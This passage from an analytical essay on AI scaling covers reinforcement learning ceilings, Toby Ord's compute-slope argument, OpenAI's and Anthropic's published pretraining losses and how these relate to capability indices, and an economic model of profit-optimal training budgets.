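The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula, as did the floor of the pretraining loss. At high compute, the S-curve turns into a power law that rises toward a ceiling, much as loss in the Chinchilla law falls toward a floor. When Khatri and colleagues fitted that power law to the first half of the run, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning every problem would be solved. Leaving out some of the earliest data lowered the prediction to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645.

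Different training recipes had different ceilings. Computing the model's final layer with more precise numbers raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per answer instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling. Other changes mostly affected speed. For example, having the model keep generating new answers while training continues wasted less processor time, so it reached about the same ceiling with less compute.

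A short experiment can therefore favour the wrong recipe, since one that improves quickly may also stop improving early. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one GPU for over 45 years. When the researchers combined the best choices and then reversed them one at a time, most of the ceilings stayed within the margin of error of 0.02, and the runs differed mainly in how quickly they improved. Most of the easy improvements to the ceiling may come from fixing a poor recipe.

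The ceiling is also specific to the model and the set of problems. Khatri and colleagues added compute by training repeatedly on the same set of about 53,000 problems, so their curve partly reflects another form of repeated data. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

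Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a ceiling is near. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, which has no ceiling because every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. When they fitted both to 200 steps of training on a 14-billion-parameter model, the curves were often nearly identical. They then extended training to almost twice the compute. A model trained only on mathematics stayed close to the log-linear prediction, but one trained on mathematics and some coding problems levelled off, as the S-curve predicted.

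Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning gave the model log-linear gains, along with steady improvement on tasks that were not in the training set. A large developer was therefore still getting predictable gains in April 2026. These results don't rule out a ceiling at higher compute, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis.

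The measure of success can also create or hide a ceiling. A pass rate can't go above 100 percent, so it has to level off even if the model keeps getting better at harder problems. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) instead used an Elo rating, a scale of playing strength with no upper limit. The rating rose log-linearly with compute, and the fitted line reliably predicted ratings for up to 100 times more compute.

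### Ord's argument from the slopes

Reinforcement learning could become too expensive long before it reaches a ceiling. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued this in October 2025 from two charts that OpenAI had published for its first reasoning model, o1. One plotted o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against reinforcement learning compute, and the other plotted it against answer-time compute. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but Ord inferred that both axes were logarithmic and covered a hundredfold range.

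Over that range, answer-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, or 30 points for every tenfold increase. Reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the slope. At 15 points per tenfold increase, going from 20 to 80 percent takes 10,000 times the compute instead of 100 times. In general, halving the slope squares the factor by which compute must grow for the same gain. A later chart for o3, OpenAI's next major reasoning model, roughly matches this, with the score rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute.

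Ord compared this with pretraining, where each jump from one GPT generation to the next, up to GPT-4, took about 100 times more compute. Existing estimates suggested that matching such a jump would take about 1,000 times more answer-time compute. Squaring that gives a million times more reinforcement learning compute.

Companies still had good reason to scale up reinforcement learning, because they started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1 percent as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9 percent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Ord thought that xAI had reached about this point with Grok 4 in July 2025 and that other companies were close behind. He concluded that perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase remained.

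One objection to the million-fold figure is that it combines several rough estimates. The slope came from charts without numbers, mostly for one competition, and the exchange rate between pretraining and answer-time compute came from other systems. A small error in either exponent greatly changes the factor. If the slope of reinforcement learning were two thirds that of answer-time compute, instead of half, the factor would be about 30,000.

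A deeper objection is that the slope isn't fixed. Ord measured it for one company's methods in 2024 and early 2025, and Khatri and colleagues found that changes in method can make training faster and raise its ceiling. Their curve is far steeper than Ord's line, since with $B$ at 1.7, going from 10 to 90 percent of the total gain takes about 13 times more compute. The two results are compatible if the slow trend from o1 to o3 was a series of steep S-curves, each with a better recipe, a stronger starting model or new problems. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this without knowing what changed between the models.

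Pretraining also affects how fast models improve during reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to teach them chess puzzles. The lower a model's pretraining loss, the better it did after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster. The researchers saw the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text.

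In the chess experiments, the best way to use a larger training budget was to increase both pretraining and reinforcement learning, while giving reinforcement learning a growing share. For the smallest model tested this way, the best share rose from 5 to 32 percent. But reinforcement learning worked poorly on models with too little pretraining.

This dependence makes sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what the model can already do. Cheng and colleagues found some support for that. After reinforcement learning, their model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, down from 3.24. But 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 answers from the original model. In the chess experiments, training sometimes brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent, mainly on hard puzzles, though it also reinforced wrong ones. Rare abilities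 can evidently become common, but neither study shows that reinforcement learning creates entirely new ones.

None of these replies removes the diminishing returns. On a log-linear curve, a better recipe reduces the compute needed for the next improvement, but under any one recipe, each further gain of the same size still takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last.

### Longer reasoning and its recurring cost

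Answer-time compute has the steeper slope in Ord's comparison, but the model uses it again for every question. A training run costs the same however many times people use the model. If a model has to write 100 times more tokens to reach a higher score, every answer at that level costs about 100 times as much.

Ord's slopes imply that tripling answer-time compute gives about the same improvement as increasing reinforcement learning tenfold. If reinforcement learning already costs as much as pretraining, the tenfold increase adds a one-time cost of nine times that of pretraining. Tripling the length of every answer adds twice the original cost of running the model over its lifetime. Longer answers are therefore cheaper for a model with few users, and more training is cheaper once the original running cost exceeds about 4.5 times the cost of pretraining.

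Longer reasoning also has limits of its own. Ord noted that a rise from 20 to 80 percent for 100 times more compute was common across models and tests, but that some combinations levelled off earlier. The simplest form of answer-time scaling, trying the same problem many times, shows one reason. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance that at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds is

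$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average has a 64 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,024 tries, but extra tries don't help with a problem it can never solve. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on BoxNet, a planning task, the original model solved 3.8 percent of problems on one try and 34 percent within 1,024 tries. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved practically all of them within 1,024 tries, so its chance of success on most of the problems must have been tiny or zero.

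Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised this limit, bringing the success rate with 1,024 tries to 51 percent. On several mathematics tests, however, the same kind of training lowered the limit, even though the model did better on a single try. Repeated tries are useful only when someone can tell which answer is right.

Developers can make longer reasoning cheaper. Meta trained Muse Spark with a penalty for thinking time. On some tests, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Meta also had several agents work on a problem in parallel. This gave better results than one agent thinking for longer, with a similar waiting time, although the company still has to pay for every agent.

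### How far the curves support the premise

The evidence for a ceiling is strongest for repeated text. Researchers have directly observed the loss rising after too many passes over the same text, and even the best training recipe was equivalent to having about five times more text. For reinforcement learning, the clearest evidence of a ceiling comes from a single model trained on a single set of problems, while Meta's results show no levelling off. Longer reasoning may become too expensive before it stops improving results.

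The idea that each use of compute has a ceiling "of its own" is the weaker part of the premise, because the ceiling for reinforcement learning depends on pretraining and the ceiling for longer reasoning depends on both. A better pretrained model therefore raises the other two ceilings, and a stall in pretraining would hold them back. Training methods matter at least as much. Stronger weight decay, more precise arithmetic and longer answers during training each moved a limit that had looked fixed under an earlier recipe.

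## Whether small gains in loss mean small gains in ability

The third premise is that a small change in loss means a small change in the range of tasks a model can do. Until late 2026, outsiders could test this mainly on models with public weights, because the leading companies rarely published their models' losses. OpenAI released its figures on 22 November 2026, and Anthropic followed on 4 December.

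### OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) to support a proposal that AI companies use loss as a shared safety limit. OpenAI had tracked the measure privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onward, the test text has been some of OpenAI's own source code, which the company keeps out of training. All the figures are for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

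*OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), on the German site KIberblick, lists the losses and the abilities that Pachocki connects with them. The perplexities can be calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
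| A newer model | about 0.76 | 2.14 | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Unknown |

Perplexity fell by only about 20 percent from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76. Over the same period, OpenAI's models went from holding a conversation to solving open math problems. Pachocki recalls that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at 0.76, solutions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread.

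The losses rank the models sensibly, but they can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know which ones and thinks it possible that nobody is testing for them yet. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), commented that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

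Pachocki also acknowledges that the floor for this code is unknown, which makes it hard to judge how large the next step is. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would cut the total loss by 9 percent. It would cut the reducible loss by 15 percent if the floor is 0.30, and by 64 percent if the floor is 0.65. A small absolute gain close to the floor could therefore remove a large share of the reducible loss. These figures don't show whether ability follows the absolute fall in loss or the share of reducible loss removed.

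### The faster fall since early 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, published by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's loss over time, leaving out an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, as the Swedish site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take OpenAI under five months at the later pace and almost three years at the earlier one.

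The 0.022 figure is an average over a very uneven period. The loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are dated a year apart by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Mowshowitz sees little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. The 2026 pace is about twice that of the year before GPT-4, not seven times.

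One possible explanation for the sudden change is that improvements may have piled up while OpenAI concentrated on reasoning models, then reached its released models together with larger training runs. In that case, part of the fall in loss is a one-time catch-up. Anthropic's record fits this account fairly well. Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR found the change less clear, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years.

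Research may also have sped up, for example because AI systems now help staff test more ideas. A catch-up should fade once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas faster research should keep the curve steep. Less than a year of data is too little to tell the two apart. Mowshowitz thinks the figures should make people more confident that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

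The shape of the curve could also be an artifact of measurement, as Toby Ord suspected. One possible cause is the tokenizer, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer cut code into tokens that were 5 percent longer, a model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to about 0.955 even if it predicted the code just as well as before. Without a correction, this could hide real progress during the flat years. Longer tokens wouldn't explain the later fall, unless OpenAI had since switched to shorter ones.

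OpenAI admits its set of held-out code is small, which makes each figure less certain. But OpenAI tested every model on the same code, so a few odd files are unlikely to produce a steady decline across several models.

A third worry is that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code without improving their predictions of other text as much. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (30 November 2026) found that losses on code, web text and a miscellaneous mix were strongly correlated across models with public weights. The choice of text made little difference to his main result. That weakens the objection, though Ivanov could not test OpenAI's models.

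The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) treats the series as evidence against the view that pretraining has stalled. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, he adds that he would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. The choice of axis matters for the first premise because OpenAI's chart shows loss against time. Better data or methods could have made the loss fall quickly even if each tenfold increase in compute still brought a smaller gain than the last.

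### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied for the company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he points to models with almost identical losses and very different abilities.

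To compare abilities, Kaplan used an internal Anthropic index that resembles the public Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), on the Japanese site oaoage, lists Kaplan's figures, which can be checked against Epoch AI's own scores.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Anthropic's index | ECI |
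|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 to 130 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores below both o1 and o3. Epoch AI's public scores give the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of tests. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for GPT-4o and o1 don't overlap, and neither do those for GPT-4.5 and o3.

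Anthropic's own models show a similar pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The comparison between GPT-4o and o1 is less surprising given that OpenAI measures loss before reinforcement learning begins, so abilities a model gains in later training can't change the figure. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), overfeed.news's summary of Pachocki's essay, reports that he makes the same point about step-by-step reasoning, which doesn't lower a model's perplexity. Kaplan's example therefore proves that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but not that a lower loss is worth little.

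GPT-4.5 is better evidence on that second question. Its loss was only 0.028 below GPT-4o's, about 3 percent, yet it scored ten points higher on Anthropic's index and seven to nine points higher on the ECI. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 and the ECI rose by about seven points. The ECI gain per unit of loss was therefore roughly three times as large from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. This estimate is very uncertain because the plausible ranges for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each span about 18 points, and OpenAI may also have improved its later training. Still, the comparison gives no sign that the small fall in loss brought only a small gain in ability.

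The third premise fits the evidence much less well over a longer period. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, and GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 in December 2025, while OpenAI's pretraining loss changed very little. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score across the industry rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the two preceding years. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

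In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's ECI scores started to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. He suggests that Anthropic may have gotten the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, only later. Others credit coding agents that help Anthropic develop its models. If nostalgebraist is right, both accelerations came from a training stage that the loss doesn't measure.

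Conversely, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but METR found no matching break in the ECI or in its own capability index. In a preliminary note on 5 December, three METR researchers suggested that this may be because models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason for longer. Better use of those tokens can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. According to Techkoll's summary of the note, the balance between the two abilities has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

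On this account, a steady rise in the ECI could hide a change in its causes. Better use of output tokens would have produced more of the gain in 2024 and 2025, and better pretraining more of it in 2026. Researchers could test this by limiting every model to the same small number of output tokens. If the account is right, the 2026 break should then be easier to see in the scores.

Loss and ability sometimes move together. Anthropic's loss curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model had a much lower loss, and that it scored clearly higher than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. Some of that gain may have come from later training rather than the lower loss. The levels of the Anthropic and OpenAI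 curves can't be compared, because each company tests on its own code.

### How much ability rises at a fixed loss

A few pairs of models can show that loss misses something, but not how much it usually misses. Ivanov estimated this with 19 reasoning models that have public weights. Their release dates ran from January 2025 to July 2026, and their sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on text from after the models' training data ended, in a form that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula,

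$$\text{ECI} = a + b \times \text{loss} + c \times \text{release date},$$

with the date in years. The coefficient $c$ is the yearly gain for models whose loss stays the same.

That gain was 6.9 ECI points a year (95 percent confidence interval, 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open-weight scores were rising by 13.3 points a year. At a fixed loss, models therefore improved 52 percent as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. The formula accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in the models' scores.

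In these results, lower loss still accounts for a substantial part of progress. The estimate implies that if the open-weight companies had stopped lowering their loss but kept improving everything else at the same pace, they would have made about half as much progress. The strict version of the third premise implies that they would have made almost none.

The estimate might not hold in that situation, though. Companies could respond to a pretraining stall by spending more on reinforcement learning, which would make the slowdown smaller. Or the stall might reduce the gains from reinforcement learning, since models with a lower pretraining loss gained more from it in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments.

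A sample of 19 models also has limits. The release date stands in for everything that changed over 18 months, including reinforcement learning, longer answers and any training aimed at particular benchmarks. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it didn't fit on his machine. Using only one company's models could change the result more, although the error bars on the new estimates still included 52 percent. He is unsure whether that figure applies to the leading closed models.

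### How a small change in the average can matter

The loss weights every token equally, but some tokens matter far more to the outcome of a task. Suppose one token in a thousand decides whether a mathematical proof works, and a better model raises the probability of the right choice at those tokens from 10 to 50 percent while predicting everything else as before. The loss at those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.69, but the average loss falls by only 0.0016, about a month's progress at OpenAI's slower pre-2026 pace.

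If a proof contains five of these choices, the old model gets all of them right once in 100,000 attempts and the new one once in 32. A company watching only the loss could easily miss the difference. The loss can also fall without the model finishing more tasks, for example if it only gets better at guessing variable names, dates or the wording of comments.

Long tasks can magnify small improvements in the same way. If a model makes a fatal mistake on 1 percent of steps, it has about a 50 percent chance of completing a 69-step task. At a mistake rate of 0.5 percent, it has about the same chance of completing a 138-step task. This assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't correct them, so real agents may behave quite differently.

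A model with a lower loss can even get fewer answers right, because the loss depends on how confident the model is as well as on whether its first choice is right. Suppose two models answer ten questions with two possible answers each. The first gives every correct answer a probability of 55 percent, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.60. The second gives the correct answer a probability of 99 percent on eight questions and 30 percent on the other two. It gets only eight right, but its average loss is 0.25.

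*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers, shows that perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate model, because a more confident model gets a better perplexity only if it is also sufficiently more accurate. The paper also proves that if a compact transformer predicts even one sequence accurately and confidently, there is another sequence that it gets wrong despite a very low perplexity. In a long text, for instance, one wrong prediction can barely change the average loss. The proof doesn't establish how common such failures are in ordinary use.

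### Percentage scores and open-ended scales

Whether ability seems to flatten also depends on how researchers measure it. A benchmark score usually gives the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. A common way to relate such a score to an underlying ability is an S-shaped curve,

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C-D)}},$$

where $s$ is the share of correct answers, $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ is the difficulty of the benchmark and $a$ sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the model gets half of the questions right. With $a$ set to 1, equal steps in ability beyond that point give these results:

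| Steps above the benchmark's difficulty | Correct answers | Gain from the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | |
| 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 4 | 98% | 3 points |

Every step adds the same amount of ability, but the score levels off because it can't go above 100 percent. A flattening score on a single benchmark is therefore poor evidence for the third premise, because the models may have stopped improving or may only be close to the benchmark's maximum score.

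The ECI avoids this ceiling by using the curve to infer ability from scores. Epoch AI estimates the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks together, choosing the values that best reproduce the observed scores. Once models master one benchmark, harder ones can still separate them. The scale has no built-in maximum, although it requires a supply of benchmarks that the best models haven't solved. The choice of scale also affected the reinforcement learning results described earlier, where pass rates had to flatten but Elo ratings could keep rising.

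An open-ended scale doesn't have to flatten, but a straight line on one doesn't prove steady progress. The size of an ECI point depends on the assumed curve, and nobody has shown that going from 130 to 140 is the same improvement as going from 140 to 150. A different formula could stretch one part of the scale and compress another without changing the models' ranking.

METR's time horizon has more familiar units. It is the time a human expert needs for software tasks that an AI system completes half the time. KIberblick reports METR's November 2026 estimate that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, so progress on this measure was not flattening.

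But equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Getting from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress on short tasks therefore required little improvement in ability, and the same growth rate at longer lengths represents a larger improvement.

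Even on the same tasks, scores for partial and complete success can differ widely. On SWE-CoWork, a November 2026 benchmark for coding agents, the best agents passed almost two thirds of the individual tests but fully solved only 8 of the 101 tasks, according to KIberblick. If each task had six independent tests, an agent that passed each test 66 percent of the time would solve about 8 percent of the tasks. Raising the pass rate to 80 percent would more than triple the share solved, to 26 percent. An employer who can use only finished work would benefit greatly from that fairly modest improvement in the test score.

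## When a larger training run stops paying

A small cut in loss can bring a large gain in ability, but a company still has to pay for the training run that produces it. The fourth premise is that this cost eventually exceeds the return.

### What the economic limit is

Let $V(C)$ be the revenue that a model trained with compute $C$ earns over its commercial life, minus the cost of running it for customers. Let $K(C)$ be the cost of training it. The economic limit is the size at which

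$$V'(C) = K'(C),$$

so that one more dollar of training brings in exactly one more dollar. Suppose a $1 billion run would earn $5 billion and a $10 billion run would earn $12 billion. Both are profitable, but the larger run costs $9 billion more and earns only $7 billion more, so it is past the limit. The reverse can happen too. A company can lose money overall while still below its limit, for instance because it pays for next year's much larger model out of this year's sales.

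Training runs could also stop growing for other reasons. A larger run might be physically impossible, chip factories and power grids might not be able to supply everyone willing to pay, or lenders might refuse to fund a run that would have been profitable. From the outside, these limits look much like an economic one, but they have different remedies. Building more factories would relieve a chip shortage, but it would make an unprofitable run worthwhile only if it made chips cheaper.

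A shortage can still move the economic limit, because it raises the price of compute. The cost of a run also includes whatever else the company could have done with the chips. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If xAI had used those chips for its own training run, it would have given up that rent.

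### A model of the most profitable size

In *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, Hao and Merrill (2026) worked out where the limit would be for a company that is the only seller of a language model. The company chooses how many parameters $N$ the model has, how many tokens $D$ to train it on and how many tokens $t$ to sell.

The quality of the model, $q$, depends on parameters and data:

$$q = \min\left(aN^{\alpha},\; bD^{\beta}\right)$$

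Only the smaller of the two terms counts, so extra parameters don't help without more data, and vice versa. This simplifies the Chinchilla law, where more parameters can partly make up for having too little data. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ describe how well the training method uses parameters and data, and both exponents are about 0.3. Hao and Merrill treat quality as one divided by the reducible loss, so halving the reducible loss doubles the quality. With exponents of 0.3, doubling it takes about 100 times the compute, close to the factor of 90 calculated earlier for the Chinchilla law.

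Each potential customer has a threshold and buys only if the model is at least that good. The thresholds follow a power law, and the number of customers that a model of quality $q$ can serve is proportional to

$$f(q) = \frac{1 - q^{-\gamma}}{\gamma}.$$

When $\gamma$ is 0, this becomes $\ln q$. This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the compute exponent of the Chinchilla law. Here $\gamma$ sets how quickly demand runs out as the model improves, and the whole result depends on it. The table gives the demand that each doubling of quality adds.

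| Rise in quality | Added demand, γ = 0 | γ = −0.77 | γ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.69 | 1.56 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.69 | 2.66 | 4 |
| 8 to 16 | 0.69 | 4.54 | 8 |

At $\gamma = -1$, demand is proportional to the rise in quality, with no diminishing returns. At $\gamma = 0$, each doubling of quality adds the same amount of demand, although it takes 100 times the compute of the previous doubling.

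The price of a token rises with demand and falls as the company sells more of them:

$$p = \omega f(q) - \delta t$$

Here $\omega$ and $\delta$ are constants. Training takes $6ND$ operations, and running the model takes $2N$ operations per token sold. If a dollar buys $H$ operations, the total cost with $t$ tokens sold is $(6ND + 2Nt)/H$. Profit is price times tokens sold, minus this cost.

To find the most profitable choice, start with sales. For any given model, the best number of tokens to sell is

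$$t^* = \frac{1}{2\delta}\left(\omega f(q) - \frac{2N}{H}\right).$$

Next, the company should never pay for parameters or data that don't raise quality, so it keeps the two terms in the quality formula equal. If the exponents are equal too, this means a fixed number of tokens per parameter, $D = \rho N$. Only the size of the model is then left to choose, and profit peaks where

$$t^*\left(\omega\frac{df}{dN} - \frac{2}{H}\right) = \frac{12\rho N}{H}.$$

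This condition is the economic limit applied to this market. The bracket on the left is the extra price per token that one more parameter brings, minus the extra running cost per token. Multiplying this by the number of tokens sold gives the added income, and the right-hand side is the added cost of training.

### How the best size responds to cheaper compute and scarce data

The solution has no simple formula, so Hao and Merrill proved upper bounds on how fast it can grow. When compute is the constraint, cheaper compute justifies larger runs. At $\gamma = 0$, the most profitable training budget in dollars grows at most in proportion to $H$, so chips that do twice as much work per dollar could at most double it. At $\gamma = -1$, the looser bound is about $H^{1.86}$.

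The picture reverses when data is the constraint. If only $D$ tokens exist, the company uses all of them and picks the model size to match, and a larger model would add cost without adding quality. The training budget is then proportional to

$$\frac{D^2}{H}.$$

Doubling the data quadruples the most profitable training budget, because the model doubles in size as well. But the budget halves if operations per dollar double, because the company trains the same model for half the price. Kim and colleagues put the growth of web text at 3 percent a year, and Hao and Merrill use an estimate of 37 percent a year for the growth in operations per dollar. If nothing else changed, the most profitable budget would shrink by about 23 percent a year at those rates.

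Better methods would offset some of that. If a new method let a model learn as much from one token as it would from five with older methods, the company could train a model five times larger on the same text, and the best budget would be five times larger. The result also depends on treating parameters and data as perfect complements. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model trained on the same text is still somewhat better, so cheaper compute would justify some growth in model size.

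### Whether present growth fits the model

Hao and Merrill then compared the bounds for the compute-limited case with trends estimated by Epoch AI. Each year, training compute was growing by a factor of 5, operations per dollar by 1.37, and the efficiency of training methods by 3. At $\gamma = 0$, which they consider a reasonable default, the bound on compute growth was about 4.1 times a year, so compute was growing too fast. At $\gamma = -1$, the bound was above seven times a year. Fivefold growth broke even at a $\gamma$ of about $-0.77$, where demand hardly diminishes with quality. If chips stopped improving, fivefold growth would exceed the bound even at $\gamma = -1$.

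This comparison is flawed because the bounds apply to dollars, while the fivefold growth is in operations. A dollar buys 1.37 times as many operations each year, so spending on the largest runs would be growing only about 3.6 times a year, which is within the bound for $\gamma = 0$.

Another step in Hao and Merrill's calculation errs in the opposite direction. A threefold gain in compute efficiency is worth about 1.7 times as many parameters and 1.7 times as many tokens. Because quality rises only as the 0.3 power of each, this improves quality by about 18 percent. Hao and Merrill instead multiply the coefficients $a$ and $b$ by 1.7, which improves quality by 73 percent. With both corrections, the bound on growth at $\gamma = -1$ falls to about 2.9 times a year, below the actual rate of 3.6. With the slightly higher exponents from Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law, the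 bound is about 3.6, the same as the actual rate. Present growth is therefore at or above the limit in even the most generous version of the model. The true optimum may be lower still, since Hao and Merrill expect that their bounds could be tightened.

The model does contain a simpler test, which doesn't require anyone to guess $\gamma$ from scaling laws. Suppose that running costs are small and $\gamma$ is negative. Price and sales each rise roughly as $N^{\alpha|\gamma|}$, so a model with 1 percent more parameters earns $2\alpha|\gamma|$ percent more revenue. Its training costs 2 percent more. At the most profitable size these two amounts of money are equal, which gives

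$$\text{training budget} = \alpha|\gamma| \times \text{revenue}.$$

The share is 30 percent at $\gamma = -1$ and 23 percent at $-0.77$. Large running costs would lower it. Under this rule, a company can increase its training budget as fast as its revenue grows, whatever the reason for the growth. Actual revenue is therefore a better guide to the limit than an assumed demand curve.

### Rivals, the floor and demand that accelerates

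The assumption of a single seller is false, although the market is concentrated. Anthropic and OpenAI earn 89 percent of the top AI startups' revenue, according to figures from The Information that The Decoder reported in June 2026.

Competition could move the limit either way. It pushes prices down and shortens the time before a rival's model makes a new one obsolete, which leaves less income to pay for training. But it also lets a company profit by taking customers from rivals. A $10 billion run might raise the whole industry's revenue by $6 billion and take another $8 billion from a rival. The company takes in $14 billion and should go ahead, though the industry as a whole loses $4 billion. Each company can therefore act sensibly while the industry's total spending goes past the point where it pays.

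The formula for quality is a bigger concern for this argument because it puts no upper limit on quality. Under the original Chinchilla law, going from $10^{26}$ to $10^{28}$ operations roughly halves the reducible loss, from 0.11 to 0.05, which is a doubling of quality in Hao and Merrill's model. The total loss falls by only about 3 percent. If customers responded to the total loss, no amount of compute could improve the product by more than about 6 percent beyond the $10^{26}$ model. Revenue per model would then be limited, and cheaper chips would eventually lower training budgets instead of raising them. The loss figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not settle which measure is closer to what customers pay for.

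Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, takes the opposite view of demand. In a 2025 essay that Hao and Merrill quote, he wrote that the value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential" and that he saw no reason for exponential growth in investment to stop soon. In Hao and Merrill's model, this would mean a $\gamma$ below $-1$, where each improvement is worth more than the last. They exclude this case because returns diminish in most industries. They also leave out the possibility that better models speed up AI research. Their quality formula covers only pretraining, so it omits whatever customers pay for the results of reinforcement learning.

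### Why steady progress needs repeated gains in efficiency

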